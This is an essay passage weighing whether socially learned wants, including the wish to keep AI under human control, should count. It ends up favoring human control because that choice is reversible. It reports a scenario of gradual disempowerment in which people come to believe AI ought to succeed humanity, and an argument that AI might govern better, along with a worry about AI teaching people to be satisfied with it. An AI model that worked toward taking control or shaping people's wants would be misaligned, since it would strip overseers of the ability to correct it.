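The objection from manufactured wants also applies to the fear of losing control to AI, which people learned from parents who praised independence and schools that praised democracy. If a want counts for nothing because society produced it, so does the wish to keep AI under human control. But the wish to hand control to AI has the same kind of origin, and so does a slave's wish to be free, if she learned from others what freedom is. The objection proves too much if it dismisses all three, because it leaves no wants by which to judge any arrangement, including the one the critic prefers.

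A more careful critic would dismiss only the wants that people would give up if they knew where those wants came from. The wish for control would probably survive, because most people who learned that their upbringing had taught them to value independence would go on valuing it. This is a guess that a survey could check. Reactance adds a little support, since it suggests that people defend their freedoms without being told to, though upbringing may still affect which freedoms they value.

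The wish could also disappear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a darker scenario in which people who profit from giving AI more power come to believe that AI ought to succeed humanity, because people like to think that what they do is right. A later majority might then vote to hand over control and be pleased with the result. Nothing would have gone wrong by the standard of that majority's wants, though many people today would consider the outcome a disaster.

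Both generations would have learned their wants from others, so where those wants came from is no reason to favor either one. A better reason to side with the earlier generation is that its choice is easier to undo. A society that keeps control of AI can give it up later, but may be unable to regain it after that. This argument for caution holds even if the earlier generation's wants are no more authentic than the later one's.

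The post also argues that if AI reliably served human interests, it might govern far better than people, who are often selfish and closed-minded, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. The case for waiting is therefore strongest while people cannot tell whether an AI system would serve them or teach them to be satisfied with whatever it did.
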